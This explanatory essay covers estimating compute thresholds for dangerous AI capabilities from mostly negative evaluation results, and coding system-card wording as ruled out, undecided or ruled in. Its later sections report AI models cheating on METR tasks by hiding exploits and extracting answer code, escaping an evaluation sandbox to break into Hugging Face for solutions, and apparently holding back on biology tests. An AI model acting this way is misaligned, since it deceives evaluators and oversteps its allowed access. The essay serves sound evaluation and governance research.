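# Estimating dangerous-capability compute thresholds from evaluations that mostly report "not found"

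## What is being estimated and what the evidence looks like

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does what its developers want. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. More training compute has, on the whole, produced more capable models. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to cap it, in the hope of preventing anyone from building a model that could, say, help a user make a biological weapon. Whoever sets the cap needs to know how much compute it takes to train such a model. The evidence comes mostly from published tests, and in most of them the testers report that they did not find the ability they were looking for.

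### Training compute and caps

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use FLOP for the number of calculations in a training run and FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, for the speed of the hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100s (AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) need around a week for 10²² FLOP. At that speed, the same chips would need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP and two centuries for 10²⁶, which is why large runs use thousands of chips at once.

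The compute count also depends on which operations are included and how they are counted, so two analysts with different rules can get different figures for the same model. The draft treaty's definition of a training run covers pre-training (the first long pass over a very large dataset) and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it includes a rule for counting operations at different numerical precisions.

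Compute thresholds already exist in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts anyone who exceeds a fixed value under more scrutiny. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Biden executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. A cap goes further and forbids training runs above the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found a strict limit on total training FLOP in four of them: 10²⁴ in the draft treaty, 10²⁵ in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in the other two. Some of this thousandfold spread presumably reflects different appetites for risk, but a good part of it reflects ignorance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make a model particularly dangerous,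 and they chose a low limit partly for that reason. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

They would rather limit what a model can do than what went into it. But a developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and can test the model only once it exists. That may be too late. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that anyone who holds a trained model can copy it easily, and that other states may have no way to verify that every copy is gone.

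Compute is a proxy for danger, and Barnett gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work. Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and the models that someone could train below the threshold must stay non-dangerous. Evaluations bear on the second condition, which also covers models nobody has trained yet. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP does not restrict a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, even if that model can walk a novice through making a pathogen.

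### Dangerous-capability evaluations and threshold compute

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the idea, lists cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation among the capabilities worth testing for. Self-proliferation includes breaking out of the local environment and acquiring the computing resources to operate elsewhere. The paper distinguishes what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and a capability evaluation tests only the ability. In some early tests, testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 checked whether it could buy certain chemical compounds, and researchers at Google DeepMind used a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen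 word.

A test result applies to one model, but a cap on training compute applies to all of them. To set a cap, the analyst has to estimate threshold compute, or C*, the least training compute at which a model has the dangerous capability. No test measures C* directly. A cap works only if it is below C*. The definition of C* is incomplete without a date and a level of elicitation effort.

The date matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", where a given level of performance takes less compute over time, from a "performance effect", where a given amount of compute buys more performance. A falling C* is the access effect for one capability. How fast it falls is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to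 reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in a year it would take about 3.3×10²⁵ at the slow rate and about 1.7×10²⁴ at the fast rate. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still keep the capability out of reach at the slow rate, but would already have failed at the fast rate.

Elicitation is the work that testers or users do to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to write out its reasoning in steps) could significantly improve its performance. The discovery didn't change the model's training compute, so C* is lower for a user who knows the technique than for one who doesn't. C* is therefore ambiguous without a stated elicitation effort,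 just as it is without a date.

C* also depends on where one draws the line between harmless and dangerous, and nobody has settled that either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but leaves important quantities uncertain. For biological risk, it lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. An analyst has to adopt a capability threshold, the level of ability that a developer or government has defined as dangerous, and use it for every model in the comparison.

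### Which way each result points

Evaluations are about models and caps are about compute, and the direction of a bound flips between the two. Suppose testers conclude that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP lacks the capability. This is an upper bound on the model: its ability lies below the dangerous level. But it is a *lower* bound on C*, because if 10²⁵ FLOP was not enough, the threshold must be higher. A positive finding does the reverse. The model's ability reaches at least the dangerous level, so C* can be no higher than the compute that went into that model. For a model with x FLOP of training compute:

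- capability absent: C* > x
- capability present: C* ≤ x

Even when the test results are correct, the second inference is safer than the first. C* is the least compute that suffices, so a single model with the capability establishes an upper bound by definition. Inferring a lower bound from a model without the capability requires extra assumptions. Such a model shows that one team, with one recipe, did not produce the capability at that scale, but another team might have used the same FLOP better. The inference also assumes that ability rises with compute, so that no smaller model can do what the larger one can't. That is usually reasonable, but Shevlane and colleagues mention capabilities with U-shaped scaling, where performance first worsens with scale and then recovers. C* also falls as methods improve, so an upper bound from 2024 still holds in 2026, but a lower bound from 2024 may not.

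Data are interval-censored when an event is known only to lie between two points. For example, if a patient tests negative for an infection in March and positive in September, the infection began somewhere in between, but the records don't show the day. *Interval censored recursive forests* (Cho, Jewell and Kosorok, 2021) writes the interval as (L, R], meaning later than L and no later than R. If the patient is still negative at the last visit, the data are right-censored, and the infection, if it ever begins, begins after that visit. If the clinic sees each patient only once, it learns only whether the infection had begun by that day, and the data are called current-status data.

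Evaluation results have the same form, with training compute in place of calendar time and the threshold C* in place of the time of onset. Testers examine one model at 10²⁵ FLOP and another at 10²⁶ and record whether each has the capability. It is less clear whether these models are like several visits by one patient or like several patients who each come once. If a single C* holds for every developer, they are like visits by one patient, and each new result can only narrow the same interval. But every model has its own data, design and training date, so arguably each has its own threshold. In that case the results are current-status data, in which each patient is observed once.

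Two problems with clinical data can also arise in AI evaluations. The March test may have missed an existing infection, so that the true onset lies outside the recorded interval. The timing of visits may also be related to the onset, since a patient who comes in because she feels ill differs from one who comes for a yearly check. Cho and colleagues assume non-informative censoring, which means that, given the patient's known characteristics, the interval provides no information about the onset except that it lies inside. This assumption may not hold for AI models, because developers choose how large to make their runs and testers choose which models to examine.

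### Six invented models

Models A to F below and their results are invented. Assume for now that the developers all used methods from the same date and that the testers applied the same capability threshold to each model. "Ruled out" means the testers judged the capability absent, "ruled in" means they showed it was present, and "undecided" means they did neither.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Outcome | Implication for C* at face value |
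|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | ruled out | above 10²⁴ |
| B | 3×10²⁴ | ruled out | above 3×10²⁴ |
| C | 10²⁵ | ruled out | above 10²⁵ |
| D | 3×10²⁵ | undecided | none |
| E | 10²⁶ | ruled in | at most 10²⁶ |
| F | 3×10²⁶ | ruled in | at most 3×10²⁶ |

If the six results are taken at face value, C* lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. These bounds come from models C and E alone, because the result on C makes those on A and B redundant, and the result on E makes the one on F redundant. Model D falls inside the interval, but whether it has the capability is unresolved. If it does, C* lies between 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵, and if it doesn't, between 3×10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A cautious regulator would presumably set the cap at the bottom of the interval, 10²⁵.

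Suppose one of the two decisive results is mistaken. If the demonstration on E was an error, the result for F still puts the upper end at 3×10²⁶. The interval grows by a factor of three, but the careful regulator's cap is still low enough. If the testers overlooked the capability in model C, the interval drops to 3×10²⁴–10²⁵, and the cap at 10²⁵ now permits a dangerous model. It could easily be worse, since a testing weakness that hid the capability in C may also have hidden it in A and B, leaving the interval with no lower end.

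The lower end of this interval may be much less secure than the upper end, and there is expert support for this view. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods still cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. A demonstration, by contrast, is hard to explain away. But a negative result is not always the weaker evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a clean test record with a single observed harm as evidence on whether a system's rate of harm is at some unacceptable level or half that level. When the harm is rare, a clean record gives almost no information and one observed harm at most doubles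 the odds of the higher rate. When the harm is common enough for the number of trials, the clean record is the stronger evidence. That comparison concerns how often a harm happens, while C* depends on whether a model has the capability at all, which one genuine success is enough to show. The security of the lower end therefore depends on how many attempts the testers made and how well they elicited the model, and the security of the upper end depends on how strong the evidence is that the success on model E was genuine.

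## Sorting published results into ruled out, undecided and ruled in

The outcomes for the six invented models were given. For a real model, the analyst has to infer the outcome from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Developers write these cards largely to explain which safeguards they chose, and a reader can easily mistake a decision about safeguards for a finding about capability.

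The safest default is to code every result as undecided. Coding a result as "ruled out" or "ruled in" requires that testers evaluated that particular model against that particular capability threshold and reached a judgement. Later sections discuss whether those judgements were correct.

### Two bars instead of one

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model needs a level's safeguards once its capabilities reach the matching threshold. In August 2025, a model met the ASL-4 threshold for weapons if it could substantially help a moderately resourced government programme, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 includes six short computational-biology tasks meant to rule this out. Outside partners helped to set two bars for each task. A model that scores below the lower one, which Anthropic calls the rule-out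 bar, is clearly unable to do the task, and a model that scores above the upper one is succeeding at it. Opus 4.1 fell below the rule-out bar on four of the six tasks.

For a single task, a score below the lower bar means "ruled out", a score above the upper bar means "ruled in", and a score in between means "undecided". The gap between the bars prevents the common mistake of counting every score below a single pass mark as absence of the capability, which would make a model that just missed look as harmless as one that made no progress.

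Judging one threshold from six tasks is harder. Opus 4.1 stayed below the lower bar on four tasks and got above it on two, and Anthropic judged its performance to be well below the ASL-4 threshold. Whether the scores support that judgement depends on how a weapons programme would use the model. If the programme needed the model to do all six tasks, one clear failure would be enough to rule out the threshold capability. But a state programme presumably employs bioinformaticians who can take over where the model fails. The six tasks are then more like a sample of the model's biological skill, and four failures leave more room for doubt. Getting from task scores to a threshold therefore takes judgement, and the developer has usually seen more evidence than it publishes. So the analyst should code the developer's stated determination and list the task scores next to it, where a sceptical reader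 can check whether they support it.

Scores also have error margins, and a result is undecided when its margin straddles the bar. On a set of creative-biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 ± 0.09 and its predecessor, Opus 4, scored 0.47 ± 0.09. Anthropic gives no bar for this test, but if the bar were 0.5, both results would be undecided.

The analyst should also note whether a threshold applies to the average attempt or the best one, because Anthropic uses both in the same document. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 problems, which is below the 50% threshold. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if the model passes it once in 30 attempts, and Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35. In the easier version of a task to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, one trial in 30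 beat the threshold, which an average would probably have hidden. The compute threshold for a capability depends on whether a model can do something at all, so a threshold on the best attempt is better for estimating it.

### Precautionary designations are undecided

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 weapons threshold concerns help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model passed this threshold, that it "cannot clearly rule out" ASL-3 risks, and that the safeguards were precautionary and provisional. The result is therefore coded as undecided.

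The same document contains two clear negatives. Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 safeguards, and it found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the ASL-3 thresholds. Opus 4 is therefore undecided at ASL-3 and ruled out at ASL-4, so each code must apply to one model at one threshold.

Anthropic based these determinations on more than its published scores. It tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the safety training, and compiled all the snapshots' scores in an internal report for the decision-makers. Most of the results in the card, however, come from the final, released model. An analyst who recomputes the code from the published scores may therefore be working with weaker performances than those behind the decision.

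Classifying models by their safeguards would produce many false positives. Anthropic also released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution, so an analyst who went by the label would count two models as having the capability when Anthropic had confirmed it in neither. Model D in the running example is undecided at 3×10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer added safeguards as a precaution and the analyst recorded D as ruled in, the upper end of the interval would drop from 10²⁶ to 3×10²⁵ without any new evidence. The opposite error, reading "has not been shown" as "absent", is more dangerous. It would raise the lower end to 3×10²⁵, and a cap there would permit a model that may well have the capability.

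GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an undecided result that was later resolved. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the threshold.

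The analyst should code Astra as undecided for August and ruled in for September, with the later code replacing the earlier one so that Astra is entered only once. This one case doesn't show that "cannot rule out" generally means "yes, but not yet proven". A developer that has already installed the stronger safeguards has little reason to spend money on clearing the model, so doubts that end in a positive finding are probably more likely to reach the public than doubts that fade.

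Sometimes a single verb determines the code. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, so the strict code is undecided. The card's negative results are firmer. None of the three models reached High in AI self-improvement, and none reached Critical in cybersecurity because, OpenAI reported, they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not work autonomously from end to end. OpenAI used stronger language for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026. According to passages from their card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI "determined" that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for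 biology and chemistry. It also determined that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol does not.

The strict reading of "treating" discards some information, since OpenAI presumably had reasons to treat GPT-5.6 as High. But it only makes the interval wider, whereas a lenient reading can put the upper end too low. Keeping the developer's exact words in the dataset lets somebody else recode the result leniently and see how much changes.

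### Models that nobody fully tested

Anthropic ran only part of its usual testing on Opus 4.1. The policy then in force required a comprehensive evaluation only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one comprehensively evaluated. That meant either at least four times the effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods), judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4. It voluntarily ran some automated tests, but skipped trials with human participants, red-teaming by experts trying to draw out dangerous help, and new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners.

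Anthropic still wrote that the model's capabilities remained below the ASL-4 thresholds in every domain it evaluated. The conservative choice is to code the model as undecided, because most of the evidence for that claim comes from tests on Opus 4. Counting both models as ruled out would use the same evidence twice, the second time for a slightly more capable model than the one Anthropic tested.

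The trigger could also distort the running example. Model C used 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 times as much as model B, and their developers used methods from the same date. If one company made both, followed Anthropic's old rule and had fully tested B less than six months earlier, it could have released C without a full evaluation. An analyst who copied B's "ruled out" to C would then move the lower end of the interval from 3×10²⁴ to 10²⁵ without any new evidence. Even this small increase in compute could cross the threshold if B was already close to it.

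A "ruled out" code can legitimately be copied from a stronger model to a weaker one, because the weaker model presumably lacks the capability too. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treated Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. Part of its reasoning was that the chemical and biological risk from Opus 5 did not exceed that from Mythos 5, a more capable Claude model that Anthropic had judged in June not to cross the CB-2 threshold. So Opus 5 can be coded "ruled out" for CB-2, with the code marked as a copy. The mark matters because Anthropic described its judgement on Mythos 5 as much less clear than those on earlier models. If that judgement is wrong, the copied code may be wrong too, and an analyst who treats the two as independent negatives will be overconfident.

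A comparison with a stronger model supports "ruled out" only if the stronger model is itself coded "ruled out". Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and chose Sonnet 5's safeguards accordingly. That is very little evidence of whether Sonnet 5 is dangerous, since a model can be far weaker than Mythos 5 and still exceed the analyst's threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the analyst would first have to choose one.

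### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, and cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This result rules the capability in if the analyst has defined the dangerous level as a horizon of eight hours, but is undecided if the level is forty hours. In the second case, entering "16" as the measured value would turn the result into a false negative.

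The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same problem with Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted route for attackers. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its full attempts, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The success rates clearly distinguish Sol from the two Astras, but not the Astras from each other. AISI stressed that the results show only a minimum of what the models can do.

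The Zero Energy result rules in less than the headlines suggest. AISI had switched off the public safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a technical error gave the models extra access at the start. The test rules in both Astras for a threshold such as "can break into an undefended simulated network", but on its own it leaves them undecided for "can break into a well-defended real company".

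Saturation weakens negative findings most. A rule-out test works because a dangerous model would pass it and the tested model fails. Once the tested model passes, the result can't rule the capability out, but the test may have been too easy to rule it in. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that if a model aces every test for a property, one should either presume that it has the property or admit that the tests were inadequate. Either is reasonable for a regulator, but for sorting results, a model that passes every rule-out test should count as undecided until somebody runs a harder one. Counting it as ruled in would let an easy test set the upper end of the interval.

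OpenAI's work on Astra shows how a developer can get past this point. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra also found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Those tests resemble the Critical threshold, which a model meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. A perfect score on known vulnerabilities would not have been enough to code that threshold as ruled in.

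Anthropic has had to rely more on judgement in its assessment of automated AI research. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says Anthropic still rates that risk "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests are saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This judgement may be sound, but the result is undecided because it doesn't meet the two-bar scheme's standard for ruling a capability out.

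### Definitions that change between documents

Two cards can use the same word to mean different things. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* reduced the company's capability levels to High and Critical and removed persuasion from the framework. Earlier persuasion ratings therefore have no later ratings to compare with, and ratings on the old scale need to be translated before they can go in the same column as new ones.

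Anthropic has revised its policy more often. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, and version 3.3 on 26 May, which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the May change a clarification and said it expected its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold to still hold under the new wording.

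An analyst can check a claim like this by asking whether one definition contains the other. If the new threshold is narrower, every model that meets it would also have met the old one, so a model ruled out under the old definition is still ruled out. A model ruled in under the old definition may not meet the new one, so its code becomes undecided until someone reassesses it. If the new threshold is broader, only positives carry over. If neither definition contains the other, nothing carries over, and the two sets of results concern different values of C*. The ASL-4 threshold of 2025, about help to state programmes, and the CB-2 threshold of 2026, about novel weapons, overlap a good deal, but neither obviously contains the other.

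The same 2026 rewrite made Anthropic's results harder to code. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, notes that version 3.0 puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. According to the summary, Mythos Preview "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold for known weapons. "Likely" is not a determination, so the strict code is undecided, but an analyst who later models the uncertainty will want to know that Anthropic leaned towards yes.

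An overall risk rating depends on safeguards and the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, so it is not a capability finding. rud.is reports that in August Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The model's abilities had not changed. Likewise, in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its assessments to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A model rated "low risk" can have the dangerous capability behind good safeguards. An analyst who codes that rating as ruled out will raise the lower end of the interval for a reason unrelated to compute.

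### A table of real determinations

Each row in the dataset needs the model version, the card version and the period the finding covers. Model names are not unique. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, distinguished from the July versions only by month, while the July versions stayed in use in some products. Cards can also change after release, as when OpenAI (2026) added results on revised alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September. The period covered can differ from the publication date, since Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, covers February to July.

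A threshold that a card doesn't address gets no code. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for High and for Critical biological capability separately, which makes it easier to see which threshold a result bears on. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical level in biology. This implies that OpenAI doesn't think it has crossed that level, but on that statement alone the code would be undecided. Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved in biology. Sequitur Research found large gains where OpenAI's own results showed little change, and thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back.

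The table applies the strict rules. Where a row depends on a comparison or on partial tests, the code column notes it.

| Developer | Date | Model and capability | Wording | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 weapons | "cannot clearly rule out" | undecided |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-4 | "have ruled out" | ruled out |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, ASL-3 | "remained below" | ruled out |
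| Anthropic | August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, ASL-4 | "remain below ASL-4 thresholds" | undecided (partial tests) |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, known weapons (CB-1) | "likely crossed", in *Section 2* | undecided |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons (CB-2) | judged not to cross | ruled out |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6, High in cyber and in biology and chemistry | "treating" as High | undecided |
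| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6, Critical in cyber | "do not reach" | ruled out |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | GPT-5.6, High in self-improvement | "None of them reach" | ruled out |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, known weapons (CB-1) | "treat the model as having" | undecided |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, novel weapons (CB-2) | "but not" | ruled out (copied from Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | February–July 2026 | Claude models, automated AI research | risk "low", in rud.is | undecided |
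| OpenAI | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | "cannot rule out", in Help Net Security | undecided |
| OpenAI | 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | "meets" | ruled in (replaces 7 August) |
| OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Critical in cyber | "meet", in thezvi | ruled in |
| OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, High in biology and chemistry | "meet", in thezvi | ruled in |
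| OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, High in self-improvement | "meets", in thezvi | ruled in |
| OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, High in self-improvement | "does not reach", in thezvi | ruled out |

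## Checking a positive finding

A genuine positive finding is valuable because more testing can't undo it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a completed task proves the model has the capability. Better testing may later show that the model can do more, but not that it can do less, so the upper bound on C* holds however badly the original testers prompted the model.

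Repeating the run guards against a lucky guess or a scoring error, but not against a flaw in the test, which will still be there the next time. Before using a positive finding to limit C*, the analyst should check that the test involved the dangerous act or something close to it, that the model succeeded without cheating or prior knowledge of the answers, and that the success didn't depend on help a real user would lack.

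### Proxies for the dangerous act

Testers can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use a proxy, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of testing whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen.

Many of the biological tests that developers reported in 2025 were proxies. For Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, researchers went through the model cards of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public sets were the most common:

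- **WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a proxy by design. To avoid publishing anything hazardous, its developers wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, as they explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Epoch AI thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz.
- **LAB-Bench** covers general biology research. One part inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.
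- **The Virology Capabilities Test** asks for help with laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

Epoch AI considered the virology test by far the most informative of the three. Even so, it concluded that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. Someone who can't answer the questions probably can't make the weapon, but someone who can answer them may still lack the manual skill, equipment or materials. Epoch AI didn't think these obstacles ruled out the risk, because some people already have access to a laboratory and virologists don't rank manual skill far above the other difficulties. It found no strong evidence that language models could enable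 amateurs to make bioweapons, but it thought the possibility was hard to exclude and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding its ASL-3 safeguards.

A question set can support the lower end of the interval for threshold compute much better than the upper end. Doing well on all three sets doesn't settle whether a model has reached a weapons threshold, even if it beats the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, found that the model scored above every human expert on each of four knowledge tests but still needed human input because of its limited judgement.

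Tests with human participants come closer to actual misuse, but it matters what the participants produce. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is evidence that the model helps people write protocols, but not that it helps them produce viruses. A wet-lab trial with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing the laboratory work.

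A more ambitious test simulates a large part of an attack from start to finish. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, calls this the most realistic strategy but warns that the organisers remove some of a real attacker's obstacles by setting a clear goal and providing the laboratory and materials. Epoch AI notes that the test can also understate the danger, since participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

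The GPT-6.2 card includes a simulation of this kind. According to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, assuming a well-resourced facility. There was not yet an indicative threshold for concerning uplift (how much help would be worrying), so no score on this test can count as a positive by itself.

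### Cheating and leaked answers

Even a test of the right ability can give a false positive if the model cheats. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 using its time-horizon test, which has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

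METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies the eight-hour danger level used earlier to illustrate saturation.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Code at an eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | undecided |
| discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | ruled in |
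| counted as successes | over 270 hours | – | ruled in |

The code therefore depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the standard method. On the most generous method, it was far ahead of both. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust, because discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

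Counting cheating as failure is the best default for an upper bound on C*, because a run in which the model copied the answer doesn't show that it can do the work. The rule probably underestimates the model somewhat, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It is better to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR believes prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help too.

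Cheating on one test can be evidence of another capability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. Because the models stole solutions, we can't tell from their answers whether they could have solved the test themselves, but the break-in is very direct evidence that they could carry out a cyberattack. To turn the break-in into a bound on C*, an analyst would still need to know which models took part and how much compute went into them.

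A model can also do well without breaking any rules because it saw the answers in training. To avoid this, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. The 39% matters more than the drop for an upper bound on the compute threshold, because it shows that Astra can write exploits for flaws it is unlikely to have seen before. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

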